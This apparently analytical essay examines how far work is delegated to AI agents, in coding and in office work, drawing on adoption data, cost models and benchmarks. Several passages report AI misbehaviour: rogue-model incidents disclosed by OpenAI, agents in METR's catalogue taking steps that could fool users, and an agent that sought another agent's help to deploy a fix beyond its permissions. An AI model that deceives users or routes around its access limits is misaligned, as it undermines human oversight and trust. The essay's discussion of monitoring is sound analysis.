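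Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Several agents with narrow assignments review each pull request. People review critical or regulated code, plus a sample of the automated approvals weighted toward risky changes. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and Anthropic estimates that the new checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the reviewer, and more comments doesn't mean that more of them are right.

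Critics worry that machines will check other machines' work while people stay responsible for work they know too little about. Manji notes that a person who validates an agent's findings checks only what the agent found, and may share its blind spots about everything else. Clinton says that Anthropic's narrowly focused review agents don't share biases or blind spots, but offers no data. Shared blind spots can greatly weaken a second review. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws, 1% of flaws get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 5% do when the second reviewer misses half of what the first one missed.

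AI and human reviewers also seem to look for different things. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked about testing, tried to understand the change and shared knowledge with colleagues. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6% of the AI reviewers'. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than the human ones did. A team that drops human review might catch as many bugs as before and still gradually lose track of how its software works. It would then be less able to judge the plans it is supposed to focus on.

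Reported incidents give each side some support. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models, most of which it discovered or disclosed only months later. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of such cases from several sources, includes five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR adds that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the catalogue, because the evidence was in the agents' logs and none of them hid it effectively. Machines are much better suited than people to reading such long logs, but someone still has to run the monitoring and act on the results.

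Clinton describes a case in which a human check worked. After a model upgrade, an agent that could diagnose faults but not deploy repairs took the initiative to ask another agent to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. The reviewer faced an unusual request at a consequential moment and had the power to stop it, but hardly any of that is true for someone answering dozens of routine permission prompts in an afternoon.

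It seems clear that approving individual commands catches little, and that replacing most of those approvals with an automated check is an improvement. It is much less certain whether people catch enough when they review plans and finished changes, because the available studies count rejections, comments and approvals, not serious mistakes caught. Anthropic's experiment suggests that someone could find out by planting a known flaw in an agent's plan or pull request and recording whether the reviewer stops it. Clinton's team already inserts malicious changes to test its AI reviewers, and could run the same test on the people who still approve the critical code.

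## What makes coding easier to delegate than other work?

Anyone who hands work to an agent has to check whether the result is right, which takes time and skill. The ease of checking code is a common explanation for why agents caught on first among programmers. Johnston and colleagues suggest that software leads because the work is digital, splits into many separate parts and produces results that people can verify. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields.

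### What programmers had before agents arrived

Programmers spent decades building ways to catch and undo each other's mistakes, and those methods work on agents' mistakes too. Some office work has similar protections.

| Feature of software | Office work that shares it | Office work that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests that run automatically | Reconciling accounts, where two totals must match | Advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit |
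| Version history that lets people undo changes | Editing a contract in a shared document | Emailing customers or paying suppliers |
| Context already stored as text | Writing a bid from a library of past bids | Deciding whom to promote |
| Practice areas separate from live systems | Trying out a budget in a copy of the spreadsheet | Negotiating with a supplier by phone |
| Users who build their own tools | Data analysis by people who write their own scripts | Casework in software that only the IT department can change |

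Tests let a coding agent find and fix some of its own mistakes before a person reviews the code. Microsoft, which sells agents, argues that delegation stalls without such feedback, so legal, finance and marketing teams must define good work and find a way to measure it. That is difficult when experts disagree about what good work is. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare finished pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models, without telling them which was which. The experts agreed only 71% of the time. They would presumably agree more often about serious mistakes, but a software test normally gives the same result whoever runs it.

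Version control limits the damage from coding mistakes. Programmers record their work as commits, which are small, reversible changes, usually on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main project until someone merges it. Emailing a customer, by contrast, is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. An office can get some of the same protection by having the agent draft the email and a person send it, but then someone has to read every draft.

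Written context helps the agent get the work right. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models are probably better at finding what they need, but they can't look up information that was never written down.

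When a coding agent keeps making the same mistake, a programmer can quickly write a test for it. Workers in other fields can now add an instruction to a skill that the agent loads. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March 1 and June 11, 2026. Unlike a test, however, a skill doesn't show whether the agent followed the instruction.

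### A rule for deciding what to delegate

The following rule is an illustration, with invented numbers, of how these features affect the decision to delegate. Delegate a task when

$$H > c + q\,d\,R + q\,(1-d)\,L$$

Here *H* is the time to do the task by hand, and *c* is the time to instruct the agent and check its work. The agent makes an error with probability *q*, and the person catches it with probability *d*. A caught error takes time *R* to repair, and a missed one causes a loss *L*. All times and losses are in hours. Tests lower *c* and raise *d*. Written context lowers *q*, and *R* and *L* are lower when changes can be undone.

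| | Coding task | Legal memo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time by hand (*H*) | 4 | 4 |
| Time to instruct and check (*c*) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of error (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of catching it (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Repair time (*R*) | 1 | 2 |
| Loss from a missed error (*L*) | 5 | 50 |
| Expected cost of delegating | 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.78 | 2 + 0.24 + 4 = 6.24 |

The coding task is worth delegating and the memo isn't, even though the agent is equally error-prone at both. Missed errors account for four of the memo's 6.24 hours, so in this example catching more errors would save more time than instructing and checking faster. Catching 90% of errors instead of 60% would reduce the total to 3.36 hours, while cutting the time to instruct and check from two hours to half an hour would reduce it only to 4.74.

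The memo also becomes worth delegating if the agent improves enough. Delegating it takes 2 + 21.2*q* hours, which falls below four hours once *q* is below about 0.094. Slow checking can therefore delay delegation without preventing it. But if work takes as long to check as to do, even a perfect agent saves no time as long as the person keeps checking.

But the person may stop checking. Suppose the lawyer spends a quarter of an hour on instructions and sends the memo out unread. The expected loss, in hours, is 0.25 + 50*q*. This is lower than the expected loss with checking once *q* falls below about 0.061. Under the rule, the lawyer would therefore stop reading the memo soon after the agent becomes reliable enough to write it. Skipping the check only makes sense if the lawyer knows the error rate, and someone who never checks is unlikely to notice if it rises.

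In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict this outcome for whole economies. They argue that people first adopted AI for things they could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect that as agents take on longer tasks, competition will push companies to use work that nobody has verified, with other people bearing some of the losses. Their model is theoretical, so it shows how this shift could happen but not how likely it is.

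Patwardhan and colleagues used a similar rule, in which an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average and doing the task by hand took 404, so trying the AI first saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, which would make experts about 1.12 times as fast. They acknowledge that their calculation omits catastrophic mistakes, which *L* is meant to cover. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

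More recent measurements of the same kind of work suggest that human time is still the main input. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts using AI spent about 23% less time on 220 of these tasks than experts without it, counting the time to give instructions, wait, review and correct. When the model GLM 5.2 did a task alone and matched or beat the assisted expert's work, it took about 84% less time than that expert. This second comparison covers only the tasks where the model succeeded, and another AI model judged the work.

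### What the rule omits

Some obstacles to delegation are hard to express in hours. A lawyer can have an agent draft a memo but may still be liable for it. Professional rules may require a qualified person to review the work however reliable the agent is, and a duty of confidentiality may prevent the lawyer from giving the client's papers to an outside AI company.

The rule also leaves out what people learn by doing the work themselves. PPC Land reports on a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who didn't, and finished only slightly faster. If junior lawyers stop drafting memos, they may become worse at finding errors in them, which would lower *d* over time. Catalini and colleagues expect automation of entry-level work to reduce the future supply of people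 who can check agents.

An omission that favours doing the work by hand is that people make mistakes too. If a lawyer working alone makes an unnoticed 50-hour mistake in 5% of memos, the memo costs

$$4 + 0.05 \times 50 = 6.5$$

hours by hand, slightly more than the 6.24 for delegating it. The agent and the lawyer checking it would let through more mistakes, at 8%, but the time saved would make up for them.

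### When one check covers several steps

Most jobs consist of several steps, and when AI does some of them in a row, a person may need to check only the last of those. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist checks only the report.

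In their model, a longer chain takes no longer to check but is more likely to fail, and after a failure the AI starts the chain again. If *t* is the time to instruct the AI and check the last step, and each *p* is the chance that the AI gets a step right, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}$$

So whether to give a step to AI depends on the steps next to it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps. Two take 8 units of time each by hand, or 6 to instruct the AI and check its work, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. The other two take 6 units each by hand or 3.5 with AI, but the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. None is worth giving to AI by itself, since even a step with the 70% success rate would take an average of 6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 8.6 units, counting repeated attempts, compared with 8 by hand.

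If the easier and harder steps alternate, the person does all four by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, which takes 6 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 12.2 units instead of 16. Reordering the same steps therefore cuts the total to about 24.2 units.

Coding often has long runs of steps that suit an agent. The agent can search the project, edit the files and run the tests on one computer, and the programmer can check the work at the end. An insurance claim might involve just as many steps that AI could do, but a phone call to the claimant or a manager's signature would interrupt them.

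Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in lists of business processes and occupational tasks, combined with data on how people use Claude. People were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer of those steps when the steps were scattered. But neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the data don't capture, so these patterns don't prove that chaining is the cause. Practitioners had documented the order of the business processes, but a language model supplied the order of the occupational tasks.

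The model probably overstates the benefit of long chains because it assumes the final check catches every failure. A report based on the wrong data can look sensible. The data scientist might have to check the data to notice the mistake, which would use up some of the time saved.

### Far more code, slightly more software

Even in software, people find some stages much easier to delegate than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimate that adopting autocomplete and then both interactive and autonomous agents increased commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases (packaged versions of the software for people to use) by 30%.

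Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

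where *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output initially grows for each 1% increase in its input. With *θ* = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the input raises output by 21%, and even unlimited input would raise it by only 26%. An office would face the same limit if agents drafted twice as many contracts but the same two partners still had to approve them.

Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole drop from commits to releases. When code is easier to produce, people may start more projects that were never worth releasing. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found a broad rise in new apps, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. That could mean the extra apps were poor or that users take time to find them. The researchers warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

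### Is code really so easy to check?

Much coding work is no easier to delegate than other work. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a program can pass them all and still have a security flaw or a design that will be hard to change later. In Anthropic's June study, people in software occupations reached verified success in only 34% of the sessions that produced code, although 89% of those sessions were at least partly successful. Partial successes account for some of the gap, but many sessions also seem to lack hard evidence that the work is right.

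People also delegate a lot of work that has no automatic test. In Anthropic's June Economic Index, Claude had the most autonomy when producing apps, websites, games and presentations, and some of the least when doing calculations. Calculations are easy to check but leave Claude little to decide. A presentation has no automatic test, but the user can look through it in a few minutes, which may be enough to make people comfortable delegating it.

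How easily work can be delegated depends on the workplace as well as the task. Johnston and colleagues find large differences between groups of users. They argue that people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if only its capability mattered, and suggest that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and review processes help explain the differences. An office could improve all of these without its work becoming more like coding.

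Where no test exists, a second AI model can judge the work, but it is less reliable than a good test. The main AI judge in Zeinali and colleagues' study agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. The two models may also share blind spots, a risk Catalini and colleagues warn about.

Agents can also make other work easier to check by turning it into code, because someone who knows what the right answer looks like can test a program without being able to write one. Anthropic's June study describes an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong at the end of the month. People outside software reached verified success in 29% of sessions that produced code, only five percentage points below people in software.

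But automatic checks improve only what they measure. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect images of its documents and to write programs that looked for problems such as blank pages and cut-off text. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The share of comparisons in which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by only five percentage points, perhaps because better formatting doesn't correct bad advice.

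Automatic checking also makes mathematics easier to delegate. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that can verify every step of a proof. People still need to confirm that the theorem and its definitions say what mathematicians mean, but that is far less work than checking the whole proof. Few legal or business questions can be stated so exactly. A script can check whether a contract limits a company's liability, but not whether a court would enforce the limit.

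## Is similar delegation appearing in other office work?

Lawyers, recruiters and analysts have begun using agents too, but they may delegate very different amounts of work. A recruiter filling an engineering job might reword the advert in Codex instead of a chatbot, which counts as adopting an agent. She might hand over a whole task by having the agent read 200 applications and write a shortlist. Or she might let it email the rejected candidates while she is at lunch, and never read what it sent. Only the last use resembles unattended coding, and most published figures on office work can't distinguish it from the others because they just show which product people used.

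### Lawyers inside and outside OpenAI

The fastest known spread of a coding agent beyond programmers happened at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues measured Codex's share of all the text that employees got from ChatGPT and Codex, counted in tokens (the short chunks in which models read and write). In January 2026, engineers already got more than half of their text from Codex, while legal and recruiting staff got almost none. The legal and recruiting share rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then reached about 75% within a month.

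OpenAI encouraged this with training sessions and regular feedback as part of a company-wide effort to adopt Codex. Codex had also gained a desktop app in February, which probably helped people who had never opened a terminal. So a legal department can change tools very quickly when its employer makes the tool, puts no limit on its use and teaches everyone how it works, but few legal departments are in that position.

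Among OpenAI's business customers, the average legal user got only 1.9% of their AI text from Codex.

| Share of AI text that came from Codex, June 2026 | Engineers | Legal staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average user at outside organisations | 26.8% | 1.9% |
| All text from the occupation at outside organisations | 88.3% | 17.6% |
| Average employee at OpenAI | 99% | Over 85% |

The average user's share is far below the occupation's overall share because a few heavy users generate much of the text. Suppose two lawyers in a hundred use only Codex, and each generates ten times as much text as a colleague who uses only ChatGPT. The average lawyer's share is then 2%, but Codex's share of all the lawyers' text is

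$$\frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 98 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

Both results are close to the real ones, so the published figures would fit a couple of enthusiasts in every hundred lawyers.

A high share of tokens doesn't mean that most of a person's work has moved to an agent. An agent generates text at every step of a job, so one job can use more tokens than many chatbot answers. A lawyer who gets 20 answers of 500 tokens each from ChatGPT and gives Codex one job that takes 30,000 tokens gets 75% of her tokens from Codex. Some people also use Codex much as they would a chatbot. In the week before June 11, about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool.

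The volume figures also suggest that OpenAI's lawyers changed less than their switch to Codex implies. OpenAI reports that the median legal employee's total output from both products grew 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, while the median engineer's grew 27-fold. These numbers are good evidence that lawyers adopted an agent, but they only weakly indicate how much work lawyers delegated to it.

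### Growth from almost nothing

OpenAI also reports that since August 2025 the number of non-developers using Codex has grown 137-fold among individual accounts, 189-fold among business accounts and 12-fold inside OpenAI. Growth was slowest inside OpenAI, the group that uses Codex most.

Very large multiples are possible only for a group that started near zero. If 10% of a group already uses a product, the number of users can't grow more than tenfold unless the group itself grows. On OpenAI's business accounts, only 17.3% of active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Suppose non-developers were as likely as everyone else to be among them, which is generous. A 189-fold rise would then imply a starting share of

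$$\frac{0.173}{189} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100, ignoring growth in the number of accounts. The multiple mainly reveals that hardly any of these people used Codex in August 2025, when it was still a programmer's tool.

The researchers' method may have inflated the multiples further. For their growth chart, they labelled people as developers or non-developers based on each person's Codex use in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. Someone who tried Codex in August and stopped using it by Christmas would have no label, and so would apparently be missing from the starting count.

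Absolute numbers are more useful than multiples. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users in June, or about a million people, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. If developers grew by 10% a month and knowledge workers by 30%, the two groups would be the same size after about eight months. So OpenAI is probably right that the user base is broadening, though its multiples make the change look larger than it is.

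Workplace surveys ask about AI of every kind, so they give a rough upper limit on how many people could be using agents at work. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites US Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stayed flat. None of these figures separates brief chatbot use from delegating a day's work to an agent.

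### How much of agents' work is software?

Estimates range from under 10% to 90%, depending on what is counted. In the sample of nearly a million agent tool calls behind Anthropic's February study, software engineering accounted for almost half, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

Counting tool calls overstates software's share of jobs, because coding agents take many small steps. If a coding job takes 20 calls and any other job takes five, 1,000 calls split evenly between software and everything else would represent 25 coding jobs and 100 other jobs. Software would make up half of the calls but a fifth of the jobs. Anthropic doesn't estimate the size of this bias.

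Software looks even more dominant in a count from outside the AI companies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to other programs, and let an agent do things like search for tickets or send an email. Software and IT tools made up 67% of the catalogue and 90% of downloads.

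Those downloads came from two libraries where programmers get code packages. They wouldn't include an accountant's use of an agent that an employer had privately connected to its ledger, so the 90% probably overstates software's share of use. The catalogue may be more useful for predicting what comes next. For example, someone published an unofficial Google Calendar tool in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own.

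Stein also found that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, grew from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Agents therefore have more ways to act outside a code project than in 2024. But Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has.

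Software is a small part of the work people do in Claude Cowork, an office product that Anthropic launched in January 2026 to offer Claude Code's abilities in a chat window. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May, of which 8.7% were software development and another 7% were infrastructure work.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Software's share |
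| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein | Downloads of agent tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 90% |
| Stein | Published agent tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 67% |
| Anthropic | Tool calls through its API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
| Anthropic | Cowork sessions | May 2026 | 8.7%, or 15.7% with infrastructure |

Programmers mostly use Claude Code for coding, so the low figure for Cowork is weak evidence about agents in general. It does show that many people use an agent for work other than programming. The sample came from more than 600,000 organisations, but Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected each hour, so the sample can't be used to estimate how much people use Cowork or how fast that use is growing.

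### Are people handing over whole tasks?

About half of the Cowork sessions fell into two categories. Business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report or building an onboarding checklist, made up 33.4%. Drafting material such as slides, posts and proposals made up 16.4%. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but seldom anyone's main duty. For example, a lawyer might have Cowork format and file documents, and spend the time saved on difficult cases.

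The data don't clearly establish this, because the classifier sorted sessions by the kind of work, ignored the user's job, and had no separate categories for finance, HR or marketing. If an accountant has Cowork reconcile two spreadsheets, the session counts as operations even though reconciling accounts is a central part of the job. Likewise, a marketer's advertising copy counts as drafting. Some unknown part of "the work around the work" is therefore the main work of the user's job.

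A survey of Claude users that Anthropic launched in April 2026 gives the company's interpretation some support. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Respondents often named judgement and management as abilities AI lacks. However, the two percentages come from different groups of people, and managers may have been more willing to fill in a survey.

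People also increasingly use Claude Code for work other than programming. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in October 2025 to about 20% in April 2026. Outside software, use grew fastest in management, sales and legal occupations, according to Anthropic. The study's main results don't break down the kinds of work by occupation, so much of the growth in writing and data analysis could come from software engineers writing design documents rather than managers and lawyers writing reports.

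*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined the use of Perplexity's browser agent, which can shop or book travel as well as help with work. Only 30% of requests were professional, while 55% were personal and 16% educational. Ten of the 90 task types accounted for 55% of requests. People tended to stick with the same uses at first but moved towards more intellectually demanding topics over time.

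People use Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, mostly for research and for producing documents and other files. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports that requests to Computer combined several dependent subtasks in one message more often than requests to Search did. About 23% of the Computer requests involved a kind of work that the same users had never attempted with Search. Language models classified the requests, and the study covers only the three months after Computer's launch in February 2026, so its users were probably unusually keen on AI. Still, the study is fairly direct evidence that people outside software hand over whole tasks.

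The study's best-known result is that Computer cut the time for matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36. The 269 minutes are an estimate of how long a person with only the search product would have taken, based on assumed times for each action. The 36 minutes appear to be Computer's 26-minute running time plus ten minutes that the researchers assumed a person spends overseeing it. Nobody measured the oversight time, but by these figures it would have to reach about four hours to cancel the saving, so Computer probably does save time.

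### Who is watching the agent?

There are few figures on how closely people supervise agents outside coding, and the best also come from Perplexity. Computer asked for approval at least once in 24.2% of the matched sessions and asked an open question in 16.9%. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* doesn't give the share of requests that people approved. If people approve nearly all requests, as Claude Code users do, it would still be unclear whether they read them.

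After a run, people's messages shifted towards checking the result and asking for more, which suggests that they had at least looked at it. But the sample was 1,000 sessions with two or more messages, so it excludes everyone who took the first result and left, the people most likely to have used it unchecked.

Leaving Computer alone is also less risky than it sounds, because only 7.9% of its sessions used a connector to an outside service. Most of the rest probably ended with a document or other file that the user could read before anyone else saw it. Letting an agent spend 26 minutes writing a market report that the user can check first is like letting a coding agent work on a separate branch. The recruiter whose agent sends emails during lunch takes a different sort of risk, because other people may read the emails before the recruiter does.

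Some office agents act with little direction. On Anthropic's ten-point scale, agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, and agents that watched an inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages scored 7.5. Both scored 1.7 for risk. These are extreme cases, so they show that unattended office work exists but not that it is common. Across all fields, 73% of tool calls seemed to involve a person in some way. A breakdown by field would be very informative, but Anthropic's report doesn't provide one.

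In ordinary chat and Cowork, people don't seem to become less involved when the work is more valuable. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid work, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Chat may account for most of these conversations, though, and people can't easily leave a chatbot to work alone when it stops after every answer.

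The evidence that workers outside software leave agents unattended is thin. It consists of long Computer runs that people rarely stop, automated reminders, and inbox monitors. There is no equivalent of the Claude Code data on how permissions and interruptions change as users gain experience.

### Is the work good enough to leave alone?

Results vary widely between tests of paid office work, partly because the tests use different standards. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a professional several hours. Agents do these tasks in Google's office software. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores highest at 75.5%, but its lead over Opus 5.5, at 73.5%, is well within the margin of error.

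Models did less well when the research group Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found that the best models then available earned about 65% of the marks on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require the agent to gather context and deal with the mess of a real workplace. A report that earns two-thirds of the marks can save an employee a lot of time, but the employee still has to check it before sending it out.

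The lowest scores come from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate so far, though newer models might do better. Much of the work is visual and requires specialist design programs, so the result is a poor guide to how agents would handle contracts or accounts.

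The index is more useful as evidence about checking AI work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. Someone who glanced at the picture would have been satisfied. They would have had to open the 3D model to catch the problem.

A second AI model wasn't a reliable way to catch such problems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with people about older models. It then accepted 18.8% of the projects by Claude Opus 4.8, whereas people accepted 8.3%. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people did, the share of its acceptances that people would have refused is

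$$\frac{18.8 - 8.3}{18.8} \approx 56\%$$

An office that relied on this judge would pass along more bad work than good. Judges will probably get better, but this one had seemed accurate until the models it judged improved.

In coding, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so a programmer can watch the long jobs more closely. Length is a poor guide to difficulty on the Remote Labor Index, where success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some tasks a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished others in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager who checked only the long projects would often check the wrong ones.

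In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's agent test, and argue that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. But workers can delegate well-defined tasks without delegating the whole job, and agents already seem good enough at many of these tasks for delegation to make sense if someone reads the result.

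### Delay, a different path or absorption?

Other office work may be following software with a delay. Adoption at OpenAI fits this pattern. Johnston and colleagues write that in the second half of 2025, the company's departments looked much like its business customers do now, with engineers using agents heavily and everyone else lagging. Within months, nearly every department had switched. If customers followed the same course, their lawyers would be using agents routinely sometime in 2027. Customers may well take longer, since most have tighter budgets than OpenAI, have client secrets to protect, and didn't develop the agents themselves.

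Office work could instead be taking a different path, in which people give agents plenty of drafting and assembling but read the result before sending it anywhere. The Cowork categories fit this, as does the low share of Computer sessions that touched an outside service. It would also make sense because most office work is much harder to check and undo than code. But people may also have asked coding agents for small pieces and read everything in the early months, so a snapshot can't show whether office work is on a different path or at an early stage of the same one.

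A third possibility is that coding tools are absorbing other work. The tools are clearly spreading. Cowork offers Claude Code's abilities through a different interface, people use Codex to write contracts and slides, and the Remote Labor Index runs its models inside Claude Code and Codex. But this spread doesn't by itself make the work easier to check, since a contract is just as hard to check whether Codex or a chatbot drafted it.

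The work changes only when people turn it into code. For example, a recruiter might have an agent write a script that sorts applications by stated rules. The evidence from programming should then carry over fairly well. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks and found that the agents were at least 88% faster but did worse work and sometimes made things up. It similarly recommends giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the rest to people.

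OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of its business staff's work with Codex. That is a large share for people who aren't engineers, but most of their use was still ordinary knowledge work. OpenAI's sales and finance teams are also probably more inclined to write scripts than those at most other companies.

Office workers outside software seem to be adopting agents as programmers did, but later, and mainly through tools that companies first built for programmers. They are also handing over whole tasks, though the evidence comes mostly from enthusiasts and from the companies selling the agents. It is unclear whether they will go on to leave agents unattended, as programmers do. Growth in adoption is only weak evidence that they will, since someone can use an agent every day and still read every word it produces.

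AI companies could answer much of this from their own records. Anthropic has published how often Claude Code users auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent, and how both change with experience. It could publish the same figures for Cowork, separating sessions that produce code from those that don't. If office work is following software, experienced users should loosen control even in sessions without code. If it isn't, they should keep approving each email and payment themselves, however long they have used the product. If coding tools are taking over office work, control should loosen mainly in the sessions that produce code.

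Error rates are harder to get, because few offices have anything like a test suite. But the planted-command experiment would adapt well. A researcher could put a wrong figure in an agent's financial summary, or remove a liability clause from a contract the agent drafted, and record how many users notice before sending the document on. With results from several fields, researchers could tell whether people check more carefully where agents make more mistakes.

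The longer companies wait to publish data on permissions, the harder it will be to interpret. If the planned rollout of auto mode to most Claude apps includes Cowork, figures from before late October 2026 would be the best baseline for office workers' own choices about permissions, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

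## Does delegated coding lead to delegated AI research?

Whether delegation spreads beyond code matters most in AI research, because agents that help build AI could lead to better agents sooner. Coding is also hard to separate from the rest of the job in this field, because AI researchers spend much of their time programming. But a researcher could hand all of that programming to an agent and still make every decision about what to study and what to believe.

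### Six steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model learns more from a small set of carefully cleaned text than from a larger, messier one. Choosing that question is the first step. The second is designing an experiment, such as training two small models with the same computing power, one on each set. Someone then has to write the code that cleans the text and trains the models, run the jobs, and restart any that crash.

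If the model trained on clean text scores two points higher on a test, someone has to interpret that result correctly. The gap could be noise, or the clean text might contain some of the test questions. The researcher then decides what to do next, such as running a larger experiment, checking another explanation or starting a different project.

The most detailed public account of how a company divides these steps is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which came out in June 2026.

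| Step | Who mostly does it at Anthropic | Best public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing questions | People | People chose the problem even in the most autonomous project described |
| Designing experiments | Both | Agents designed every experiment in one safety project |
| Writing code | Agents | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code as of May 2026 |
| Running jobs | Agents, if the goal is fixed | Claude made training code about 52 times as fast in a repeated test |
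| Reading results | Both | Agents interpreted their own tests in the safety project, with no published error rate |
| Deciding what comes next | People | Claude's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64% of selected cases |

The middle column is an interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by step. It does say that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

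### From code to experiments

The evidence is strongest for code. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that reach Anthropic's production codebase, so it omits much of the code that researchers write for a single experiment. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

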